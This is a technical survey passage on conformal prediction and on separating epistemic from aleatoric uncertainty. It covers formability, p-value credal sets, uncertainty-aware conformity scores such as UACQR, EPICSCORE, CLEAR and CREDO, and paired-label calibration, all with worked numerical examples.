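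Here λ is the probability cutoff found by calibration, H_λ is averaged over inputs, and D is the extra loss from choosing sets by the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. But a small example shows that D does not capture everything that model error adds. Suppose every image has true probabilities of 0.60 for fox squirrel, 0.25 for gray fox, 0.10 for marten and 0.05 for badger, and the target is 80%. One model is correct and another swaps the probabilities of gray fox and marten:

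| | Correct model | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff λ | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Set size | 2 | 3 |
| Conformal entropy H_λ | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Model-error term D | 0 | 0 |
| Miscoverage divided by λ | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The swapped model has to include gray fox to reach 80%, so its sets grow from two labels to three. Model error alone caused this growth, yet D is zero because the error lowered the cutoff, and the three-label set happens to be optimal at the lower cutoff. The extra size is instead counted in the entropy term, which should have measured noise.

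The main theorem of Zhang and Bates bounds how much the average set size drops when a classifier receives additional features. Apart from terms for model error and calibration, the drop lies between two values of the information that the new features give about the label, measured with H_λ at the cutoffs before and after the features are added. This information differs from the mutual information in BALD, which is between the label and the model's parameters. New features can make an outcome more predictable, so the drop in set size after adding them is mostly a drop in aleatoric uncertainty.

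Zhang and Bates also prove that blurring the new features or adding noise to them can't increase how much those features reduce the average set size, again apart from the effects of model error and calibration. In tests on 11 datasets, apparent violations of these results shrank as the calibration sets grew. The true probabilities were known only for the synthetic datasets, so on real data they had to set the model-error term to zero. They describe the real-data results as corroboration, not strict validation.

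Set size can also favor different features from Shannon information, because it depends on λ near the cutoff while Shannon information averages over all λ. Zhang and Bates built up inputs one feature at a time and measured the average size of 90% sets along the way:

| Rule for choosing the next feature | Synthetic data, 40 classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest drop in set size | 2.24 | 12.68 |
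| Most Shannon information | 2.45 | 13.76 |
| Largest gain in accuracy | 3.61 | 12.87 |
| Random | 3.05 | 14.24 |

The first rule has an advantage because it targets the quantity in the table, but on the synthetic data it was slightly less accurate than Shannon information (75.0% versus 76.7%).

All of this applies to averages, and the size of an individual set may be a poor measure of the noise at that input. According to *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026), Hagos and Lundström compared set sizes with human annotations on several datasets with overlapping classes and found only very weak to weak correlations.

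### Full and split conformal sets

Split conformal prediction fits the model once. Full conformal prediction, the older and more expensive version, doesn't set any labeled data aside. It tries out each candidate label c for a new input x in turn:

1. Add the pair (x, c) to the labeled data, as if c were the true label.
2. Retrain or fine-tune the model on the enlarged data.
3. Score all the examples with the new model, including the added one.
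4. Keep c if its score is not among the worst.

Both versions guarantee marginal coverage. Because the full version trains on more data, one would expect its sets to be smaller, but sometimes they are larger. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, trace this to epistemic uncertainty. They call the difference between a label's predicted probability and the cutoff its margin, so a set contains the labels whose margins are not negative. Then

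full margin = split margin + A + Φ − T

A is the change from also training on the calibration data, and T is how much the added pair raises the cutoff. Φ, called formability, is the rise in the probability of c caused by training on (x, c). One invented example hardly changes the model where data are plentiful, but where data are scarce, the model gives more probability to whatever label the example carries, and wrong labels enter the set.

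For a Bayesian model, formability has an exact link to posterior variance. Let p_θ be the probability of c under parameters θ, and let w be its average over the current posterior. Observing c multiplies the weight of each θ by p_θ/w, so the new prediction is E[p_θ²]/w. The rise is

Φ = E[p_θ²]/w − w = Var(p_θ)/w

and therefore Var(p_θ) = w · Φ.

This holds for the gambler's unknown coin. If every bias is equally likely, w for heads is 1/2. One head raises her prediction to 2/3, so Φ is 1/6, and the product 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 is the variance of a uniform distribution on [0, 1]. For the trick coin, one head raises the prediction from 1/2 to 1, so the product is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is also the correct variance. After eight heads in ten tosses of the unknown coin, another head would raise the prediction only from 3/4 to 10/13, and the product falls to 0.014.

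However, the link is to formability, not set size. The difference in size between full and split sets also includes A and T, which can cancel the effect of Φ. The difference also reduces each margin to a yes or no. In experiments by Zargarbashi and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and a citation network, full sets were larger than split sets when calibration data were scarce. The gap narrowed and eventually reversed as they added calibration data or reduced the number of features. A small gap can therefore mean either that the model is well determined or that two opposite effects cancel out.

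They tested formability itself on three overlapping clusters of points, one per class. A test point stayed at the center while the clusters moved closer together, so more data surrounded it but its three possible labels remained almost equally likely. The entropy of the model's prediction stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 of its maximum. The variance computed from formability fell from 0.276 to 0.061, as an epistemic measure should. The demonstration is clean, but it used a two-dimensional problem and a simple model.

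On larger problems, Zargarbashi and colleagues judged formability mainly by how well it predicted which answers were wrong. It was close to the best existing methods on images and graphs, but did worse than plain entropy on multiple-choice questions for small language models. Retraining those models would have taken too much computation, so they used a single approximate update instead. The difference in set size performed poorly on all three kinds of data.

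A measure of total uncertainty can pass this test too. A more relevant check grouped CIFAR-10 images by how much their human annotators (about 51 per image) disagreed, so that aleatoric uncertainty was roughly constant within each group. Formability performed close to the best methods within these groups. It was weaker at detecting images with added Gaussian noise, and a related measure that sums Φ without the weights w did better than formability on out-of-distribution data.

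The exact version requires training the model once for every possible label of every new input. Like posterior variance, it stays low when a misspecified model has plenty of data.

### The profile of p-values

A cheaper way to get more out of conformal prediction is to keep the numbers that the set discards. Each candidate label has a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as bad as its own:

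π(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x, y)) / (n + 1)

The prediction set for error rate α contains every label y whose p-value π(y) is greater than α. Suppose three labels have p-values of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.06 for one image and 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 for another. At α = 0.05 both sets contain all three labels, even though only the first image has one label with a much higher p-value than the others.

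In *Quantifying Epistemic Predictive Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) turn the whole profile of p-values into a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. They first raise the largest p-value to 1, which changes a prediction set only if it would have been empty. The credal set then contains every distribution in which the probability of any group of labels is at most the largest p-value in that group. The conformal set for α is the smallest set of labels that has probability at least 1 − α under every distribution in the credal set.

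The width of the credal set can then measure uncertainty. The largest gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that the set allows for any group of labels equals the second-largest p-value, which is 0.08 for the first image and 0.80 for the second. This gap is one minus the score long known in conformal prediction as confidence. It does not depend on how well the top label fits, so it is 0.30 whether the two largest p-values are 0.90 and 0.30 or 0.32 and 0.30.

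For numerical outcomes, the profile contains no such information. The usual scores grow continuously from zero as y moves away from the prediction, so every input has the same range of p-values, and any measure based only on that range is constant. Intervals can still vary in width, but Chau and colleagues point out that this variation comes from the fitted model, not the conformal step.

The first version of the paper presents these measures as epistemic. A later version describes them as total uncertainty, and one of its experiments supports the change. Chau and colleagues simulated a three-class problem that the fitted model could represent exactly, and increased the training and calibration sets to 30,000 examples each. The second-largest p-value averaged 0.1625, almost the same as the 0.1629 obtained with the true probabilities and a very large calibration set. This limiting value was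 zero only when the features fully determined the label. With 30,000 examples in each set, there was almost nothing left to learn, so an epistemic measure should have been near zero.

As another example, suppose every case is a toss of a coin known to be fair, and the model is correct. All scores then tie, and both labels get a p-value of 1 if ties count in full. The credal set therefore contains every possible probability of heads, even though that probability is known to be 1/2.

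The profile usually measures total uncertainty better than set size does. In experiments from the first version of their paper, Chau and colleagues let a classifier abstain on its most uncertain inputs and averaged its accuracy over all abstention rates. On CIFAR-100, this average was 88.2% with the second-largest p-value and 81.5% to 86.8% with set sizes at five error rates. When they used the measures to choose training labels for a letter-recognition task, final accuracy was 82.0% with the second-largest p-value and 80.8% to 81.3% with set sizes. The best error rate for set size varied across the tasks.

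The later version adds a harder comparison, with uncertainty measures taken directly from the model's probabilities. One of these, one minus the highest predicted probability, needs no calibration set. In the abstention task with three adaptive scores, which take account of a label's rank among the model's predictions, it beat a weighted sum of the p-values on all seven combinations of dataset and model. Results for choosing training labels were mixed. With one of the adaptive scores, the second-largest p-value performed best on two of four datasets. With the simpler score of one minus the label's probability, the second-largest p-value did about as well as the model's second-highest probability, as expected, because the two then rank inputs in the same order apart from ties.

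## Can a conformity score be made to reflect epistemic uncertainty?

The plain residual gives every input the same interval width because it includes no estimate of epistemic uncertainty at that input. Several recent methods build such an estimate into the conformity score, using ensemble disagreement or the spread of a Bayesian posterior, so that intervals widen where training data are scarce. Marginal coverage holds however poor the estimate is, but a poor estimate widens the intervals for the wrong inputs.

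### Why a new score keeps the guarantee

The coverage proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it holds for any fixed function that scores both the calibration examples and the new one. That function can include an ensemble's disagreement or the distance to the nearest training example. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes conformal prediction as a way to build on an existing prediction model, which the user can score with any suitable measure of performance.

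An analyst must fix the score function before looking at the calibration outcomes. If the analyst tries 50 estimates of epistemic uncertainty and keeps the one that gives the narrowest intervals on the calibration set, that estimate may suit the calibration examples better than new ones, so coverage can fall below the target. Choosing the estimate on separate data avoids this problem.

Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, use the training data to define nested intervals for each input, which grow with a number t from the empty set to the whole real line. They then choose the smallest t at which the intervals contain at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the n calibration outcomes. Every such family of intervals has marginal coverage, so a designer can choose for which inputs the intervals grow fastest.

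### Normalized residuals

A normalized score divides the residual by a scale u(x):

s(x, y) = |y − f̂(x)| / u(x)

The interval is then f̂(x) ± q̂ · u(x). In the standard version, u(x) estimates the noise, for example with a second model that learns the typical size of the residuals. Rossellini and colleagues point out that the best u(x) may have to combine epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. One candidate is the total standard deviation from the variance split, u(x) = √(σ²(x) + v(x)), where σ² is the noise variance and v is the variance of the ensemble's predictions.

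Suppose 90% of inputs lie in a region with plenty of training data and 10% in a sparse one. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. The model is almost exact in the dense region, but in the sparse region its errors vary from input to input with a standard deviation of 2. If the noise and the model's errors are normally distributed, residuals have a standard deviation of 1 in the dense region and √5 ≈ 2.24 in the sparse one.

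Take an outcome 3 units above the prediction. Its plain score is 3 in both regions. Its augmented score is 3/1 = 3 at a dense input but 3/2.24 = 1.34 at a sparse one, where a miss of that size is common. For a 90% target and a large calibration set, the intervals are:

| Score | Dense interval | Dense coverage | Sparse interval | Sparse coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain residual | ±1.84 | 93% | ±1.84 | 59% |
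| Augmented, correct ensemble variance | ±1.64 | 90% | ±3.68 | 90% |
| Augmented, ensemble variance 83% too low | ±1.77 | 92% | ±2.29 | 69% |
| Augmented, the two regions' variances swapped | ±2.10 | 96% | ±0.94 | 32% |

All four scores have 90% coverage overall. The third row uses the shortfall that Jiménez and colleagues measured for a deep ensemble with 100 training examples, and its score recovers only about a third of the missing coverage. In the last row, the ensemble members disagree where the model is accurate and agree where it is wrong, so coverage on the sparse inputs is lower than with no epistemic estimate.

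Even with the correct variance, coverage is 90% only on average over the sparse inputs. Where the model's prediction is off by 4, the interval of ±3.68 contains the outcome 37% of the time. Ensemble spread can at best indicate the typical size of errors for a given kind of input.

On real data nobody knows the coverage at each input, so researchers often use the interval score. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times any distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower is better, and the true 5% and 95% quantiles give the lowest average. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, computed the score for several methods on 13 datasets. Dividing residuals by estimated noise gave a better score than using plain residuals on nine of them, including house prices, where the score fell by 23%. On data about Tennessee school pupils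 it rose by 23%, so dividing by a bad estimate can make the score much worse.

### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019, replaces the point prediction with estimates of two quantiles. For a 90% interval these are q_lo(x), below which 5% of outcomes should fall, and q_hi(x), below which 95% should fall. A model can learn q_hi from a lopsided loss that charges 0.95 for each unit by which an outcome exceeds the estimate and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. The average loss is lowest when 95% of outcomes lie below the estimate. The conformity score is

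s(x, y) = max(q_lo(x) − y, y − q_hi(x))

The conformity score is the distance from y to the nearer end of the estimated interval [q_lo(x), q_hi(x)], with a minus sign if y lies inside. Calibration gives a threshold t, and the final interval runs from q_lo(x) − t to q_hi(x) + t. If the estimated intervals were too wide on the calibration data, t is negative and they shrink.

The interval between the quantiles adapts to the noise, and can be asymmetric where the outcomes are skewed. With perfect quantile estimates, CQR would have conditional coverage. But the estimates have epistemic errors, which tend to be larger where data are scarce, while t is the same everywhere. A variant called CQR-r multiplies t by the gap between the quantiles. Rossellini and colleagues argue that this scales t by the wrong uncertainty, because the gap reflects noise, which the quantiles already account for. In a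 medical study, a poorly represented group of patients may have a narrower range of outcomes than a well-represented one. CQR-r would then add less width for the poorly represented group, even though its quantile estimates are less certain.

### Widening intervals by ensemble spread

Rossellini and colleagues train an ensemble of quantile models and use its disagreement in two ways. The scaling version, UACQR-S, returns

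[q_lo(x) − t · g_lo(x), q_hi(x) + t · g_hi(x)]

where g_lo and g_hi are the standard deviations of the ensemble's estimates of each quantile. Suppose the estimated interval runs from 8 to 12 at two inputs, and the standard deviations are 0.2 at the dense input and 2 at the sparse one. With t = 1 the intervals become [7.8, 12.2] and [6, 14].

The percentile version, UACQR-P, sorts the ensemble members' estimates of each quantile. With 100 members and t = 90, the interval's upper end is the 90th smallest estimate of the upper quantile, and its lower end is the 11th smallest estimate of the lower quantile. Where the members agree, changing t barely changes the interval. If even the most extreme estimates do not give enough coverage, the method returns the whole real line.

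They tested UACQR-S and UACQR-P on an artificial problem with 100 examples. At the left end of the input range, the true curve oscillates rapidly, noise is low and examples are sparse. Over 150 repetitions, CQR and CQR-r fell far short of 90% coverage near the left end and exceeded it elsewhere, while UACQR-S and UACQR-P stayed close to 90% across the whole range. This is direct evidence of better conditional coverage, but the conditions were favorable because the networks overfitted heavily by design, which left a large correction for conformal calibration to distribute.

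With forests of decision trees as the ensemble, UACQR-P had the lowest interval score on seven of nine real datasets, 1% to 8% below the best competitor. UACQR-S's score was within 2% of CQR's on all nine. Rossellini and colleagues explain that the forests often had close to 90% coverage before calibration, so t was small and the scale it multiplied had little effect.

A worse problem arises if the estimated intervals cover too much on average. Then t is negative, and UACQR-S shrinks the intervals most where the ensemble disagrees most. With t = −0.5, the two intervals in the example become [8.1, 11.9] and [9, 11], so the sparse input gets the narrower one.

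The ranking of the two versions also depends on the ensemble. Cabezas and colleagues used boosted trees instead of forests, so each tree corrected the errors of the earlier ones. In their tests, UACQR-P scored worse than ordinary CQR on all 13 datasets, while UACQR-S scored better than CQR on nine.

### EPICSCORE

Cabezas and colleagues wanted a method that works with any score, including scores for classification. Their method, EPICSCORE, models how the score itself varies from input to input:

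1. Fit the prediction model on the training data and choose any conformity score s(x, y).
2. Split the calibration set in two and compute the scores of the examples in one part, D.
3. Fit a Bayesian model of the score's distribution at each input to D. Averaging over its posterior gives F(s | x, D), the predicted probability that the score at x is at most s.
4. Define the new score s′(x, y) = F(s(x, y) | x, D), which lies between 0 and 1.
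5. Compute s′ for the other part of the calibration set and find the threshold t in the usual way.
6. Return every y with s(x, y) ≤ F⁻¹(t | x, D).

The new score measures how extreme a residual is for that input. If the original score is the plain residual and the Bayesian model predicts a normal distribution for it with mean μ(x) and standard deviation τ(x), the interval is

f̂(x) ± (μ(x) + τ(x) · Φ⁻¹(t))

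where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. The paper prints a version centered on f̂ − μ, which can't be right, because the residual is a distance and the interval must be symmetric around the prediction. Suppose μ is 1 at both a dense and a sparse input, and τ is 0.5 at the dense one and 1.5 at the sparse one, where few scores were available. With t = 0.9, the intervals are ±1.64 and ±2.92.

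Marginal coverage follows because D and the examples used to set t are separate. Cabezas and colleagues also prove that, for independent draws from one distribution, coverage at each input approaches 1 − α as the calibration set grows. They assume that F(s | x, D) converges to the true distribution of the score, uniformly over all scores and inputs, so the Bayesian model must be able to represent that distribution and must have enough data everywhere. The theorem therefore applies in the limit where no epistemic uncertainty about the score remains, and it gives little information about coverage in a sparse region with a finite sample.

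In the experiments on the 13 datasets, the strongest version of EPICSCORE modeled the scores with a neural network that outputs a mixture of normal distributions, and used Monte Carlo dropout to approximate the posterior. All methods had about 90% coverage. When applied to residuals, this version had a lower (better) interval score than noise-normalized residuals on 12 datasets and tied on one. When applied to CQR, it had interval scores between 1% worse and 24% better than those of CQR alone.

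Part of the gain over CQR probably came from a weak starting model. The boosted trees used at most 1,000 small corrections at a very low learning rate. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from some of the same researchers, let the software tune that rate. CQR's interval score then fell from 20.5 to 10.5 on aircraft-noise data and from 39.2 to 15.3 on power-plant data. The improvement from adding EPICSCORE shrank to between 0% and 5% on the 12 datasets in that paper. The comparison is loose because the two papers also divided the data differently, but the smaller improvement is what one would expect if the score model had mostly been learning where the undertrained trees made large errors.

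That is useful to learn, but it differs from estimating epistemic uncertainty. A model of the score reflects the combined effects of noise, bias and scarce data. The experiments did not include a baseline that used the same score model without Bayesian averaging, so they can't show how much the epistemic part contributed.

For class labels, the exact version of s′ is the total posterior predictive probability of all labels that fit at least as well as y. It depends on the Bayesian model only through the averaged prediction, so it gives the fair coin and the unknown one the same score.

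Cabezas and colleagues tested an approximate version on CIFAR-100 with a target coverage of 80%. When they grouped the prediction sets by size, coverage in the worst group was 73% with EPICSCORE and 55% with adaptive prediction sets, a standard score based on summed class probabilities. EPICSCORE also gave larger sets among the 150 most isolated images, as intended, although this result doesn't separate unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones.

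### Separate factors for each uncertainty

UACQR-S takes the size of the noise estimate as given and tunes only the epistemic addition. A scale that simply adds two variances fixes their proportion in advance. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, tune both parts, using intervals of the form

f̂(x) ± (γ₁ · aleatoric(x) + γ₂ · epistemic(x)), with γ₂ = λγ₁

The method estimates the epistemic part by retraining the best of several models on 100 random resamples of the training data and measuring the predictions' spread around their median. It estimates the aleatoric part by quantile regression on the residuals. Each part can differ in size above and below the prediction. The method then tries more than 4,000 values of λ between 0 and 100. For each λ, it finds the smallest γ₁ that gives the required coverage on held-out data. It keeps the λ with the lowest quantile loss, which is α/4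 times the interval score.

The default version chooses λ and γ₁ on the same held-out examples, so it loses the finite-sample guarantee. A "conformalized" version restores the guarantee by choosing λ on one part of the data and γ₁ on another. Azizi and colleagues recommend the default because it wastes less data, and they report coverage close to the target in practice.

They compared 95% intervals on 17 datasets, with ten random splits of each. The baselines' average excess over CLEAR was:

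| Baseline | Interval width | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated ensemble spread alone | +17.5% | +15.8% |
| CQR on the outcomes, with resampling | +28.3% | +34.4% |
| CQR on the residuals, with resampling | +3.0% | +9.4% |

Most of the advantage over CQR thus came from fitting quantiles to residuals, which requires no epistemic estimate. The last row better isolates the effect of the epistemic term. Adding it narrowed the intervals only slightly but reduced the loss more, which suggests that it moved width to inputs that needed wider intervals. Results were consistent with this in simulations where the true coverage was known. With constant noise and a single feature, residual-based CQR fell below its 90% target far from the center of the data, intervals based on ensemble spread alone became much too wide there, and CLEAR stayed near 90% throughout.

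CLEAR also outperformed both forms of UACQR on 14 of the 17 datasets and did worse than them on one, which records insurance charges. On one dataset, UACQR-P returned infinitely wide intervals in one run out of ten.

House prices in Ames, Iowa, provide a check on whether the factors are meaningful. The ratio of calibrated epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty was 0.03 with only two features, 7.7 with all 80 features, and 250 with all 80 features and only a fifth of the training data. These changes are in the right direction, since removing features increases aleatoric uncertainty and removing data increases epistemic uncertainty. The size of the ratio is less trustworthy. In the last case λ was 100, the largest value tried, so allowing larger values might have given a different ratio. Azizi and colleagues also note that λ shifts weight away from whichever estimate is unreliable, so a high ratio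 can mean either that epistemic uncertainty dominates or that the aleatoric estimate was bad.

For classifiers, *JUCAL* applies the same idea to an ensemble's logits, the raw scores from which each network computes its probabilities. If f_m is the logit vector of member m and f̄ is the average over members, the adjusted logits are

((1 − c₂) · f̄ + c₂ · f_m) / c₁

The factor c₁ makes every member more or less confident, and c₂ stretches or shrinks their disagreement. The method picks the pair with the best log-likelihood on held-out data, then averages the members' probabilities. Suppose two members' probabilities for a label are 0.9 and 0.6 on one image and 0.75 each on another, so both averages are 0.75. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the first average drops to 0.67 and the second stays at 0.75, whereas rescaling the averaged predictions would give both images the same probability.

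On six text-classification tasks, *JUCAL* reports up to 15% lower log loss than existing calibration methods and prediction sets up to 20% smaller at equal coverage. The procedure has no coverage guarantee of its own, but a user could compute a conformity score from its probabilities and calibrate the score on fresh data.

### Coverage where data are scarce

Average scores don't reveal whether the extra width reaches sparse regions. In *CREDO*, Cabezas and colleagues test this by flagging the most isolated 5% of test inputs, after compressing the features to two dimensions, and measuring coverage there. They also compare interval widths at these outliers with widths at the most central fifth of the ordinary inputs. Their own method, also called CREDO, draws many plausible quantile pairs from a Bayesian model, discards the most extreme, forms an interval that spans the rest, and calibrates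 that interval as in CQR. For a target of 90%, the results were:

| Method | Outlier coverage, school pupils | Outlier coverage, average of 12 datasets | Outlier width ÷ central width, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 79% | 86% | 1.02 |
| EPICSCORE | 80% | 87% | 1.07 |
| UACQR-S | 85% | 88% | 1.06 |
| UACQR-P | 85% | 88% | 1.08 |
| CREDO | 88% | 90% | 1.15 |

CQR's intervals were narrower at outliers than at central inputs on six of the 12 datasets. The epistemic scores make only small corrections to this. EPICSCORE and UACQR leave at least half of CQR's average shortfall, while CREDO closes it. However, CREDO used a Bayesian neural network and the other methods used boosted trees, so the difference may come from the underlying model as much as from the score. Compressing dozens of features to two dimensions is also a crude way to find sparse regions.

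CREDO can report how much of each interval's width comes from noise, from disagreement among the plausible quantiles, and from calibration. An interval 8 units wide might divide into 5, 2 and 1. The other methods offer less because, as *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) notes, conformal uncertainty scores reflect label variability, model estimation and limited calibration data together. But calibration checks only the coverage of the whole interval, not how its width is divided. If the Bayesian model had attributed 6 units to noise and 1 to disagreement, the interval and its coverage would be the same. Fitting a straight line to a curve would produce this kind of misattribution.

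Calibration also does little to ensure coverage in the sparse regions these methods are meant for. If 1% of inputs are sparse, a calibration set of 500 contains about five of them. The threshold for 90% coverage is the 451st smallest score, and five examples can move it by at most five places, however badly the intervals fail there. The multiplier t therefore comes almost entirely from dense inputs, where disagreement is small, but the method also applies it to sparse inputs, where disagreement is large. If only 0.1% of inputs are sparse, there is a 61% chance that the calibration set contains none of them. CLEAR's choice of λ is somewhat more sensitive to sparse inputs, because quantile loss grows with the distance of a miss and a few distant misses can outweigh many near ones, but it still needs at least a few sparse examples.

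Full conformal prediction can respond to sparse regions without changing the score, through the formability that Zargarbashi and colleagues describe. This signal doesn't depend on nearby calibration examples, but computing it requires repeated retraining.

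## What data would allow a guaranteed separation?

Conformal calibration can't check how a method divides uncertainty between noise and ignorance, because an ordinary dataset has only one label per input. A second, independent label for the same input can help show whether the label for that input varies.

### One label or two

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) use X-ray scans to illustrate the problem in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Suppose a model cannot tell the scans in a large group apart, and gives each one a 50% probability of showing a bone that needs a cast. The uncertainty is purely aleatoric if every scan is as ambiguous as a fair coin toss, and purely epistemic if half of the scans clearly call for a cast, half clearly don't, and the model misses the difference. With one label per scan, both groups produce an even mixture of yes and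 no, so the labels look the same in both cases.

Suppose a second doctor labels each scan independently. If each scan has a clear answer, the two doctors always agree. If the scans are ambiguous, they agree half the time, so the probability of ten agreements in a row is 1/1,024.

The same idea works for any mixture of cases. If p is the true probability of a yes for one scan, two independent labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Let m be the average of p over the group and d the share of pairs that disagree. Then

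Var(p) = m(1 − m) − d/2

Two independent binary labels per input are enough to separate label noise from variation in the true probabilities within a group of inputs. If m is the fraction of labels equal to 1, the total variance is m(1 − m), and single labels can be used to estimate only this total. If d is the fraction of pairs that disagree, the noise variance is d/2, and the remainder, m(1 − m) − d/2, is the variance of the true probabilities. For m = 1/2, that remainder is 0 if half of the pairs disagree and 1/4 if none do.

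Pairs also reveal misspecification. In the earlier example where a label is 1 exactly when two features differ, an ensemble of linear classifiers wrongly gave all the uncertainty as noise. Two labels for the same input would always agree, which would show that the noise is zero. For numerical outcomes, half the squared difference between two measurements at the same input averages to the noise variance. Repeated measurements would give a noise variance of 0.010 for the parabola, whereas the straight-line fit gave 0.099.

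Single labels can substitute for pairs of labels for the same input only under an assumption that links different inputs. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) describes the usual assumption that nearby inputs have similar label probabilities, so their labels can be treated as repeated draws from roughly the same distribution. If this assumption is wrong, the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is also wrong.

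### Why no loss on single labels rewards honesty

Log loss rewards an honest report of a probability. One might hope for a similar loss L(Q̂, y) that compares a reported second-order distribution Q̂ with an observed label y, and is lowest on average only when Q̂ is what the learner believes. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that no such loss exists. The core of the argument takes one line. If the learner believes Q, and p̄ is the average prediction under Q, then the expected loss of reporting Q̂ is

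E_{p∼Q} E_{y∼p}[L(Q̂, y)] = Σ p̄(y) L(Q̂, y)

The expected loss of a report depends on the belief Q only through Q's average. A gambler who knows that a coin is fair and one who knows nothing about it have the same average, 1/2, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. Therefore, no loss function can make each of them strictly prefer to report her own belief.

The theorems in the 2023 paper make a further claim that is too strong: for two broad classes of losses, an honest report isn't even among the optimal ones. With two labels, one of these classes includes the squared error of the average prediction. An honest report is optimal for that loss, as is any other report with the same average.

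Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to trying to learn a distribution over probabilities without a sample of probabilities. No such sample is available, because the true probability at an input is a single fixed number. *Calibration resolves epistemic uncertainty* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, likewise notes that this second-order distribution exists only in our conception of it. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning such a distribution has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which influences how much uncertainty the learner reports.

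### What this means for evidential networks

Evidential networks learn their second-order distributions from single labels. A typical loss averages a standard loss, such as log loss or squared error, over the reported distribution and adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from a uniform distribution. Without the penalty, the average is always lower for a single point than for a spread-out distribution with the same mean. For example, after six heads in ten tosses, the report that minimizes the loss is complete certainty that the chance of heads is 0.6.

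With the penalty, λ sets the width of the reported distribution. For a coin that has landed heads half the time, the best report under squared error is approximately a normal distribution with standard deviation √λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.16 after both ten tosses and a million, because the penalty applies to every example and more data does not weaken it.

In simulations by Bengs and colleagues, ten tosses of a fair coin produced complete certainty with λ = 0.00001 and an almost uniform distribution with λ = 10. The simulated spread shrank with more tosses, as it would if the penalty applied once to the whole dataset, but its size still depended on λ. One could lower λ as data accumulate, but then the designer's schedule would determine the reported uncertainty. An evidential network may still rank inputs usefully because its architecture links similar inputs, but the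 size of its epistemic estimate is largely a design choice.

### Predicting pairs of labels

With two labels per input, an ordinary loss is enough. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict both labels jointly. They call a model second-order calibrated if, within each group of inputs that it treats alike, its prediction equals the average of the true label probabilities and its reported covariance equals the covariance of those probabilities. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on label pairs, so minimizing log loss on pairs encourages second-order calibration.

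The epistemic variance for a label y comes from two predictions, one made before seeing any label and one made after seeing that the first label was y:

V(y) = p̂(y) · [p̂(y | first label is y) − p̂(y)]

The formula has the same form as the one linking formability to posterior variance, so V is again 1/4 for a coin with either two heads or two tails and 0 for a coin known to be fair. Formability depends on how a model responds to an invented label, whereas here the network learns from real pairs how much the first label should change its prediction.

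If the model is calibrated on pairs, V equals the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. Chebyshev's inequality then gives an interval for the true probability. If V = 0.0005 for a group of inputs, the prediction is within √(0.0005/0.05) = 0.1 of the true probability for at least 95% of them.

Training doesn't ensure calibration, so Johnson and colleagues also give a guarantee for any model with two possible labels. It relies on a held-out set of pairs and on the identity

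E[(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)] = (p − p̂)²

The two labels are independent given the input, so their noise cancels in expectation when the model's errors on them are multiplied. With a single label, the expected squared error would also include the noise, p(1 − p). Dividing each product by the model's variance estimate and averaging over the held-out pairs shows how much to inflate that estimate. The resulting intervals are valid without any assumption about how probabilities vary between inputs, whereas an impossibility result by Barber (2020) rules out such intervals for single labels. But the guarantee holds only on average over inputs, and the method can require a lot of data. The published illustration used a million pairs and treated any variance below 0.0004 as 0.0004.

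For an experiment, Johnson and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has more than 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They trained the pair model on two random labels at a time and gave the other methods the same labels as separate examples. In a harder version they added classes and scrambled the central pixels. The table compares each method's average variance estimate with its actual squared error, both summed over classes:

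| Method | Estimate | Actual | Estimate, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP network | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

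The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task while its estimate stayed the same. Pair prediction's estimate followed the error closely, and its SNGP version was as accurate as the ordinary SNGP network. But overfitted models occasionally produced negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues discouraged with an extra penalty.

The method also works for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about digits of π, phrased in various ways. The ratio C = p̂(y)/p̂(y | first response is y) limits the chance that a response is false. Suppose the model knows nothing about a digit, and "That is seven" has probability q if the digit is seven and 0 if it isn't. Given no earlier response, the model assigns the statement probability q/10. Given the same statement from a reliable source, it assigns q. So C = 1/10, and the chance of a false statement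 is at most 1 − C = 90%. This limit doesn't depend on q, because the ratio cancels the uncertainty about phrasing.

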